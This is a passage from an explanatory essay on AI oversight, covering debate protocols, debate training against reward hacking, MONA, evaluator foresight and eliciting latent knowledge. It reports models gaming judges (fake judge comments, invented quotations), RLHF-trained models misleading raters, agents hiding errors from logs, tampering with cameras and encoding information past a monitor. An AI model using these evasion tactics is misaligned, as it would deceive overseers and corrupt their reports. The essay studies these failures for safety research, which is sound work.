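The check requires repeated samples. In the paper's example, an AI reviews research on caffeine and learning, and Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a certain study flawed. The judge can ask many raters and count how many find it flawed. But the next three years will happen only once, so nobody can count how often the supplier goes bankrupt. The hospital could ask raters whether they expect a bankruptcy, but that would only check whether Alice had correctly predicted their opinions.

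### Flaws that nobody can find

The PSPACE result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, judged by other people. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can pick a number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't say which without learning something about the factors. If the debate continues, the dishonest debater splits the ranges again, and almost every small claim that the judge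 could check will be true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a real judge, since the two sides' arguments look so different. But they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs. The dishonest debater keeps adding relevant claims, each with about a 50% chance of being true if the overall answer is wrong. With ten such independent claims, the chance that all are true is less than one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly contains an error, but neither debater knows where.

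A debater defending a long-range plan can make so many claims that the opponent can't find the false one. Alice could defend the supplier with 200 statements about its market, customers and finances. Bob might have good reason to distrust the conclusion, because similar firms have failed, but be unable to identify the false statement. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can be justifiably 90% confident about many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step. Experienced people often have a justified sense of how projects turn out that they couldn't prove this way, so debate may fail to convey it.

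Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 scheme with the shared random numbers, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob looks for one bad step, and the judge examines only that step. The number of human judgments therefore doesn't have to grow with the length of the argument, and an honest debater doesn't need much more computation than it takes to solve the task.

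This requires debaters who can predict human judgments accurately, and an argument short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* says that the version of an argument a human can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is short. When judgments are uncertain, the final answer must also not be too sensitive to small errors in them. If the probability of each judgment changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is small compared with the square root of the number of steps.

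*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice splits her argument into sub-claims. Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. She then splits that sub-claim, and the process repeats until a person judges the last claim.

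Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error the same way in the next round, he is off by about one point, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

To win, an honest Alice must be able to split the question into sub-claims she can answer. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument fails whenever any one of its 100 steps fails, ρ is 100, because a 1%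 doubt about each step could add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

The protocol can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from a false one, so it accepts neither. A bankruptcy forecast that draws on many separate signs, such as debts, late accounts and departing staff, might pass, but one that follows a chain of events over three years probably wouldn't. The stability condition has been hard to get right, and a July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Bob can counter a dishonest Alice even without stability, but the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round.

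### What judges gained in experiments

In the earliest debate experiments, Irving and colleagues used a judge that was an image classifier and received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two players who saw the whole image committed to different digits and took turns choosing pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of the time.

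In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) did something similar with text, letting debaters quote from a passage that the judge couldn't read. Judges did better with debates than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran a comparison that involved no training and mostly hid nothing from the judge, and they found smaller gains or none. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage in the text experiments also shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of it came from finding evidence. Debaters can settle a question about a hidden passage, like the one about clause 14, by quoting the text, but they have no such text to quote when the question is whether a bankruptcy will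 happen.

Two later experiments tested whether debate can correct what people already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a false belief.

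The table shows how often people were right before and after. The COVID-19 figures come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and the others from Carro and colleagues.

| Topic and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

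People learned from hearing both sides, but not from a lone adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues hid no text from the judges, so the debaters' advantage was that they knew more. Among the AI judges in the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Someone already knew the answers to all these questions.

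Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, with no information hidden from it, then judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised a balanced accuracy score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models they tested and made no clear difference for the other two.

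It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the condition makes sense. It is discouraging for forecasts, because a judge can check an objection to a program by running it on the input the critic says will break it, but the hospital manager has no such test for Bob's 30% forecast.

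### Training the debaters

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, so they don't show whether debate still helps an evaluator after both sides have been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

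Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. She declared problems flawed and inserted comments written as if by the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained such comments. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her best accuracy with Bob was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers.

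These tricks are single-step hacks, which MONA doesn't prevent. Debate could therefore complement one-step training, as Farquhar and colleagues hoped AI assistance would.

But Bob also learned tricks. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit him to 50 to 150 words, which also keeps him from explaining a subtle error properly. Under one set of instructions, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only for defeating Alice, and by late in training he rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. In that setting, a rebuttal from Alice helped the judge, whereas Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals made no difference with untrained debaters.

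Kenton and colleagues describe parallel work by Wells and colleagues in which training also made solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They think debate training leads to this by default unless developers restrict the players. An opponent rewarded for finding hidden harms will also be rewarded for alleging harms that merely sound convincing. The researchers could measure how often that happened in mathematics, but for a plan whose effects arrive in three years, they would have nothing to measure against until then.

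### Debating the future

In the closest tests to debate on future events, groups of models share their reasoning and revise their forecasts, but there is no judge and no opponent trained to win. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of three copies of the same model forecast no better after deliberating. The paper reports tentative evidence that groups of different models improved.

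*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a proof that, under a simple model of how agents update their beliefs, discussion among agents with identical information doesn't raise their expected accuracy. The paper therefore starts the agents with different information. The proof doesn't cover a debate before a weaker judge, who can learn from the debaters even if they learn nothing from each other. But it does suggest that Alice and Bob, as copies of one model with the same documents, won't become better forecasters by arguing, so the judge can at best match their accuracy.

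Ngo expected debates about actions to benefit greatly if the judge could refer to later outcomes. Outcomes would reveal the coin and let developers score probabilities fairly, which Barnes and Christiano found they needed to do. Suppose the honest estimate for an event is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score fixes this by heavily penalising confident mistakes. Each debater receives the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, which averages −0.10 for the honest debater and −0.18 for the dishonest one.

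The obvious drawback is the wait, which would be three years for the hospital. Waiting also brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks. If the manager decides the debate by whether the hospital is content in three years, Alice gains from anything that keeps it content, such as advising it in the second year to stop comparing prices. Debate offers some protection that a plain outcome score doesn't, because Bob can point out that the hospital is content only because it stopped comparing prices. This works only if Bob knows about the advice and the manager believes him.

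An easier compromise would be for the debaters to practise on other people's old decisions. Alice and Bob could argue about contracts that hospitals signed years ago, using only what was known at the time, and developers could score them on what happened next. Neither debater could have influenced those outcomes, so the scores would create no incentive to manipulate outcomes. The developers would have to make sure the models hadn't already read how each case ended. The developers would also learn least about plans that no hospital has tried, which are the ones that matter most here.

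## How well can evaluators foresee consequences, and what is lost where they cannot?

Scoring old predictions against what happened next would also show how much foresight evaluators have. Every scheme for training on judgments has to make an assumption about this, but few studies measure it directly. Some of the best evidence comes from scientific research, where people judge a plan before anyone carries it out and can judge it again after seeing the results.

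### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In earlier studies, experts sometimes rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than other experts' ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) tested whether such ideas also lead to better research. It recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. The table shows how average ratings, out of 10, changed from proposal to finished project, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports them.

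| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers of the proposals expected the model's ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. After the experiments, the ratings were 4.13 and 4.78. The experts' higher rating after the experiments could be due to chance, but the model's ideas clearly dropped more on all four ratings. The small changes for the experts' ideas don't prove that reviewers foresaw each result, since overrated and underrated ideas cancel out in an average.

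One likely reason for the difference is how the model's ideas were chosen. The system wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Suppose all 4,000 ideas were equally good, and each rating was off by a random amount, typically about 1 point. The top-rated idea would then be overrated by about 3.6 points, because it was the luckiest of 4,000. A program ranked the ideas and people reviewed them, so the reviewers would overrate the chosen ideas only where they tend to make the same mistakes as the program. But training on approval also selects for whatever an evaluator rates highly, so we should expect evaluators to be less accurate about a trained agent's proposals than about ordinary ones.

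### When experts agree with each other

Many plans never get a second rating. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which often has no clear measure of success. A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

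The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least 2 points above the other. A model is correct if it ranks the same proposal higher. The best model, Fable 5, was correct 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the original researcher 77% of the time.

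These figures measure agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have turned out better. Still, agreement does limit how accurate the experts can be. When two of them disagree about which proposal is better, one must be wrong. If they agree on a share A of the pairs, their average accuracy is therefore at most

A + (1 − A)/2 = (1 + A)/2

Before discussion and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs written for the same question. Their average accuracy was therefore at most 76.5%. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, it was about 62%. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion. The 77% applies only to the clearest cases, but an evaluator who scores everything an agent does must also judge the unclear ones.

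Agreement sets no lower limit on accuracy. Two evaluators who share a false belief can agree every time and always be wrong.

The models' low scores partly reflect correctable flaws. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the people had also worked quickly, at about ten minutes per proposal, and that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

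Other tests compare predictions with something that happened later. In *TastyBench*, models predicted which papers would gather citations faster. They did badly, but the test's developers suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research. An OpenAI test called Bio-Probe comes closer to testing the foresight that approval requires. The model reads about a biology experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The 21 results come from academics who haven't published them, so the model can't have read the answers. But 21 is so few that someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about one time in ten.

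Models do much better when they can learn from results as they go. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs an experiment, a separate program runs it, and the model uses the result to design the next one. On eight AI research tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. *TasteVal* and TASTE differ in too many ways to compare directly. But an evaluator who must approve a three-year project needs to know in advance whether it will work, unlike a researcher who can run an experiment in an hour.

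### When most forecasters make the same mistake

Consulting other people helps an evaluator only if those people make different mistakes. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened. All three groups of forecasters underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, did so the most, along with the general public, while AI experts did better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that rate by July.

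The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, but still predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, whereas models reached 94% by September.

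The errors didn't all go the same way. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or the wider economy so far. Todd also traces many of the misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the slow and the fast trend. The misses are therefore closer to one big mistake than to dozens of separate ones, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasters go wrong together.

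Averaging forecasts reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If a hundred forecasters make independent errors of typical size 10, their average is typically off by about 1. If they all make the same error of 10, the average is still off by 10. An evaluator who consulted superforecasters, AI experts and the public in early 2025 would have heard three different numbers, most of them too low.

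Misjudging the speed of change also produces larger errors the further ahead someone forecasts. On Sherburn's main measure, the research skill of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. A forecast that assumed the old pace would continue would have been too low by a factor of 1.7 after three months and by a factor of 5 after nine, all because of that one initial mistake. Sherburn found no such acceleration in the models' final scores, so a forecaster's record depends partly on what they chose to predict.

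### Move 37

When evaluators can't foresee that an action will turn out well, an agent trained on their approval won't learn to take it. The best-known example, which Byrnes cited against process-based supervision, is a move that the program AlphaGo made in its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move, the 37th of the second game, baffled top players, who took it for a blunder but understood after the game that it was brilliant.

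AlphaGo learned partly by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. If an odd-looking move led to more wins than the alternatives, training could make the program play it more often, even if nobody knew why it worked. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

Suppose an odd move wins 60% of games from some position and the standard move wins 55%. An expert who scores moves by how promising they look gives the odd move 0.30 and the standard move 0.55. An agent trained one step at a time on those scores learns the standard move and wins five fewer games in every hundred. Playing more games doesn't help, because even if the agent tries the odd move a thousand times and wins 600 games, those wins don't change the move's score.

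The reward for winning at Go also can't be wrong. In most other tasks, an agent that does well with a strategy nobody understands may have discovered something valuable, or it may have reached a situation where the reward no longer measures what its designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues stress that people can't always tell which has happened, or even notice anything unusual. Training on approval excludes both the valuable discoveries and the cases where the reward fails.

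Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the strange strategies are harmful, and how harmful they are. Suppose a strategy that works as hoped gains a company 5 points, while one that exploits a fault in the reward loses it 200. Adopting such strategies produces a net gain on average only if fewer than 1 in 41 are harmful. In Go none of them are, so refusing them gives up the gains without preventing any harm. For an agent that buys supplies for a hospital, nobody knows what share are harmful.

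Mathematical proofs resemble Go in this respect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentioned a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof was obtained in November 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude and written in Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but they can do that before the search for a proof begins.

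An agent can therefore learn from a reward of 1 when Lean accepts its proof and 0 when it doesn't. No evaluator has to foresee that a strange intermediate result will be useful 200 pages later. Scoring each step by how promising it looks to a mathematician would introduce human misjudgments, and Lean can check the proof without those scores. This is a large part of why developers turned back to outcome rewards in mathematics and programming.

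### Is it easier to judge a plan than to find one?

Ngo thought approval would be a disadvantage well beyond games, in any task that needs new strategies. With an ordinary reward, developers only have to say which results are good, and the agent works out which actions lead to them. With approval, the evaluator has to work that out for every action, and Ngo doubted that anyone would take on so much prediction. He asked how defenders of one-step training would supervise an agent until it was superhuman at Go without judging outcomes or benefiting greatly from seeing them.

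Shah conceded that if people could specify a reward correctly, making them give approval instead would be a significant handicap. His answer to the question about Go was to strengthen the evaluator through amplification or debate until it is better than the agent. The agent can then be superhuman without surpassing its evaluator. It can also find strategies that are new to everyone, as long as the evaluator would have found them given enough time. This approach depends on building such an evaluator, and the debate experiments described earlier show only modest progress on questions that nobody can check.

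Farquhar and colleagues reply, without assuming a superhuman evaluator, that it's easier to evaluate a plan than to come up with it and carry it out. A restaurant owner who couldn't design a kitchen may still see that one of twenty designs would save the cooks a lot of walking. If approval trains an agent to produce designs like that every time, the agent becomes a much better designer than the owner.

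How far this works depends on how rare good plans are. Suppose 1 in 100 of the agent's plans is excellent, and the evaluator approves 90% of those but also mistakenly approves 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 plans, it approves 90 of the 100 excellent ones and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only about 15% of the approved plans are excellent, so training mostly reinforces plans that only look excellent. For even half of the approved plans to be excellent, the evaluator's error rate on the others would have to be below 1%. If excellent plans were ten times rarer, that error rate would have to be about ten times lower.

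So an evaluator can be quite good at judging plans but still not good enough to pick out the rarest ones. The safety researchers in TASTE agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance until they had discussed the proposals and set aside their less confident judgments. For proposals like these, judging may not be much easier than planning, because both depend on predicting what will happen. The kitchen plan is easier to judge because the owner can count the steps between the stove and the sink on the drawing.

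There is some evidence that an agent can improve beyond its evaluator. In MONA's two language-model tasks, a copy of the same model judged the agent, and the agent's true performance still rose during training. But the researchers had told the model to program badly at first, which left easy improvements to make. The score also didn't depend only on the evaluator's judgment, since part of it came from running the code or comparing loan decisions with labels.

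The agent can also explain a plan before the evaluator scores it, though the explanation may mislead the evaluator. Approval can teach an agent to propose surprising plans that make sense as soon as someone gives the reason. Other surprising plans make sense only after they have worked, and AlphaGo's Move 37 seems to have been one of these, at least for the people watching.

Poor foresight does less harm when the next step can undo a mistake. Shah gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive evaluator might approve of clicking "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". At the next step the evaluator sees the menu and approves of going back, so the agent wastes a few clicks but still books the table. Shah would let the evaluator see the page each click opens before scoring the click, which he thought was mostly safe and would prevent many such errors. With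 this one step of hindsight, the evaluator has to predict only what happens after that page.

Not every weak evaluator produces an agent that is merely slow. With Heath's learned evaluator, even the best agent usually failed at its task.

### Whether to accept the cost now

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA in 2025, partly because agents were still weak and did fairly low-stakes work. Shah added in a discussion of the paper that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet.

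The exception to this advice is that developers may need MONA already if they care a great deal about some safety property, can't accept even rare hidden failures, and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the bacteria it can reach and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. In the loan task, an agent given ordinary training against a monitor ended up writing summaries that conveyed nationality in ways the monitor missed. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against long-horizon training wherever a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, unless the developer is willing to tolerate hidden reasoning.

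They also said their general advice would change once agents become capable enough, especially if the agents look able to copy themselves to other computers. Developers should then presume that some important hacks will go undetected or be impossible to fix, and MONA may be necessary, though not sufficient.

The revised paper still advises against using MONA on current systems, but the agents of 2026 are much stronger than the ones it described, and MIRI found that they often cheat. This weakens the claim that serious hacking is rare. It doesn't by itself show that developers can no longer find and fix such hacking, since somebody had to notice the cheating before MIRI could describe it.

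The published experiments don't measure how much performance a developer would lose by using MONA on ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which an agent could benefit from hacking. They had tried more realistic tasks first but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. By the time readers asked for a comparison on such tasks, the core team had moved on to other projects. One of the researchers replied that the comparison was probably more feasible than when the team started, and that they would be glad to see someone else do it.

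## When does evaluator foresight fail without anyone noticing?

Developers who stop training on outcomes also lose a warning signal. The server agent from earlier scored 80 for deleting the old backups. When the disk failed a week later, the score stayed at 80, and nothing in training made the agent less likely to delete backups again.

Collecting more approval scores doesn't help, because a reward model trained on a thousand of them learns to predict the evaluator more accurately, including the evaluator's mistake. Training then favours whatever evaluators overrate, so average approval could rise from 0.85 to 0.95 while the share of plans that work falls from 80% to 50%. A developer who watched only approval would think the agent was steadily improving.

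Somebody would notice a crashed server. The more dangerous errors are those that nobody traces back to the agent, or that people discover only after it has repeated them many times.

### A consequence nobody could predict

Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor poisonous, unlike most of the alternatives. Almost any panel of experts would have approved them. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

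An agent trained on evaluators' approval in the 1930s would have learned to recommend CFCs. A debate wouldn't have helped, since neither side knew how CFCs react with ozone. Training on outcomes would have failed too, unless the developers had waited 40 years and thought to measure ozone.

As with Move 37, ordinary training has an advantage when the result arrives quickly. An agent rewarded for durable repairs can learn within a season to avoid a glue that fails in damp weather, whatever the evaluator believes about the glue. Nobody can estimate the size of an error they haven't thought of, so the error bound from earlier can't be used to detect unforeseen harm.

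### When the agent's presentation changes the prediction

An evaluator often learns about a plan from the agent that proposes it, so the agent can influence the forecast, as the chatbots that sold televisions did. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in a common form of RLHF, without instructing any model to deceive. Some of their models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, while another wrote programs. People then judged each model's work from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

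| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

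The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The story models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model learned to write less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones. A detection method had worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted flaws, but it did no better than chance here.

Later work casts doubt on part of this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the stories. When they gave the full text to both the reward model and the model being trained, and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again,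 it learned very little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with general preferences, and didn't repeat the study with people. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they argue that the original experiment provides little evidence about how often normal training has this effect. The human judgments are still informative, because people were fooled more often even with the whole story in front of them, though they had little time to read it.

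The faulty setup may be the more relevant one for long-range plans. A reward model without access to the story can only judge whether an argument sounds right. Someone evaluating a three-year plan is in a similar position, and nobody can supply the missing information. But the run with restored cuts suggests that an uninformed evaluator doesn't always produce a misleading agent.

AI judges make the same kind of mistake. Elasky and colleagues sorted their judges' errors and found that accepting wrong solutions accounted for at least 70% of them in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats.

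### Facts the evaluator can't see

An agent can also get undeserved approval by controlling what the evaluator sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an agent that installs software while a person reads only the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages.

The person scores a log by averaging the return over what they think might have happened, so training maximises this apparent return instead of the true one. For example, suppose a successful installation is worth 5 and skipping it is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, and one with a hidden error is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The installation succeeds half the time, and when it does, the log shows success whether or not the agent was hiding errors.

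An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, they value an empty log at 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5. They therefore prefer it to a visible error, which they value at −4.

| What the agent does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
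| Installs and hides any errors | −0.5 | 1.75 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.5 |

Training selects the worst of the three. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to believe that more than two-thirds of empty logs hide a failure. Once the agent has learned the trick, every empty log hides a failure, but the evaluator's estimate is still 25%. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaved would score it correctly, but they consider this unrealistic.

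Lang and colleagues call the agent's behaviour deceptive inflation. An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem, overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse outcome to look good. For example, some installations produce no message when they succeed. If the evaluator assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training leads to behaviour worse than the truly best behaviour, the agent must be engaging in deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

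Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. In four small simulated tests, training with this correction found the best behaviour in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. The correction requires knowing what the evaluator believes, and even that may not be enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the evaluator's scores can't be used to work out how the evaluator would value each case.

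These examples concern the present, but forecasts depend on beliefs about it. An evaluator who wrongly believes the software is installed will also be wrong about how the server will run next month.

### Many reasonable steps

Harm can also build up from decisions that each look sensible. Suppose an agent suggests one small saving to a hospital manager each month, and each saving removes 2% of the remaining spare beds. The manager compares each proposal with the previous month's capacity and sees almost no difference. After three years, about 48% of the spare beds are left (0.98³⁶), and the hospital can't cope with a bad winter.

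One-step training doesn't reward the agent for setting up later gains, but the agent can still produce this sequence without planning it, because each step earns approval by itself.

Christiano describes a similar process across a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. People can use it to learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police forces that use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer might end up suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. For a while, people would be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

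Approval is easy to measure quickly, like the results in most of his examples, so relying on a thoughtful evaluator may not fix the problem. If the hospital manager judges safety from the agent's own summaries, approval may end up measuring little more than how reassuring those summaries are.

### What the agent knows but the evaluator can't check

In some of these cases, the agent may have information about the problem. Christiano calls information inaccessible when a model has it, people can't check it, and the model doesn't report it as a by-product of learning things they can check. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a society that has machine learning but not Newton's physics. People there could train a model to predict the planets' positions in the sky and check its predictions every night. The model might rely on something like gravity without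 being able to explain it.

A model that learns to predict consequences a day ahead might also predict them well a year ahead, but nobody can check that during training. Christiano said he didn't know whether such long-range predictions would count as accessible.

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on how to get a model to reveal information that its evaluators lack, a problem they named eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The forum page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that looks for actions leading to good pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model must represent the tampering to predict the pictures correctly, but the evaluator sees only pictures of happy people.

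If we ask a model whether anyone will tamper with the cameras, its answer may be dishonest even if we trained it on questions whose answers people know. Two different agents would pass this training. One reports what it believes, while the other works out what the evaluator would believe and reports that. Suppose both get full marks by correctly answering 1,000 questions about disks that the evaluator has inspected. The next disk has a fault that the agents can detect but the evaluator can't. The honest agent reports the fault, and the other one tells the evaluator that the disk is fine.

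*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into a theorem. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn their pattern, then every agent that performs as well as possible simulates the evaluator, because an honest one would lose points whenever the evaluator was wrong.

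The theorem doesn't give the probability of a dishonest agent. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour honest agents in some other way, for instance by examining what happens inside the network.

### Attempts to get at hidden knowledge

By 2026, researchers had several partial methods for eliciting knowledge that a model withholds. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested such methods on Chinese language models that give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they seem to know the facts. Across 90 questions, the models gave more truthful answers when the researchers dropped the usual chat format, showed them examples of honest answers, or trained them to be honest about unrelated subjects, though no method removed all the false answers. A censored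 model could also judge whether its own answers were false almost as well as an uncensored model could.

These researchers could check the answers against a list of more than 1,500 facts. An evaluator who asks a model about the hospital's next three years has no such list, so they can't tell whether the method has worked.

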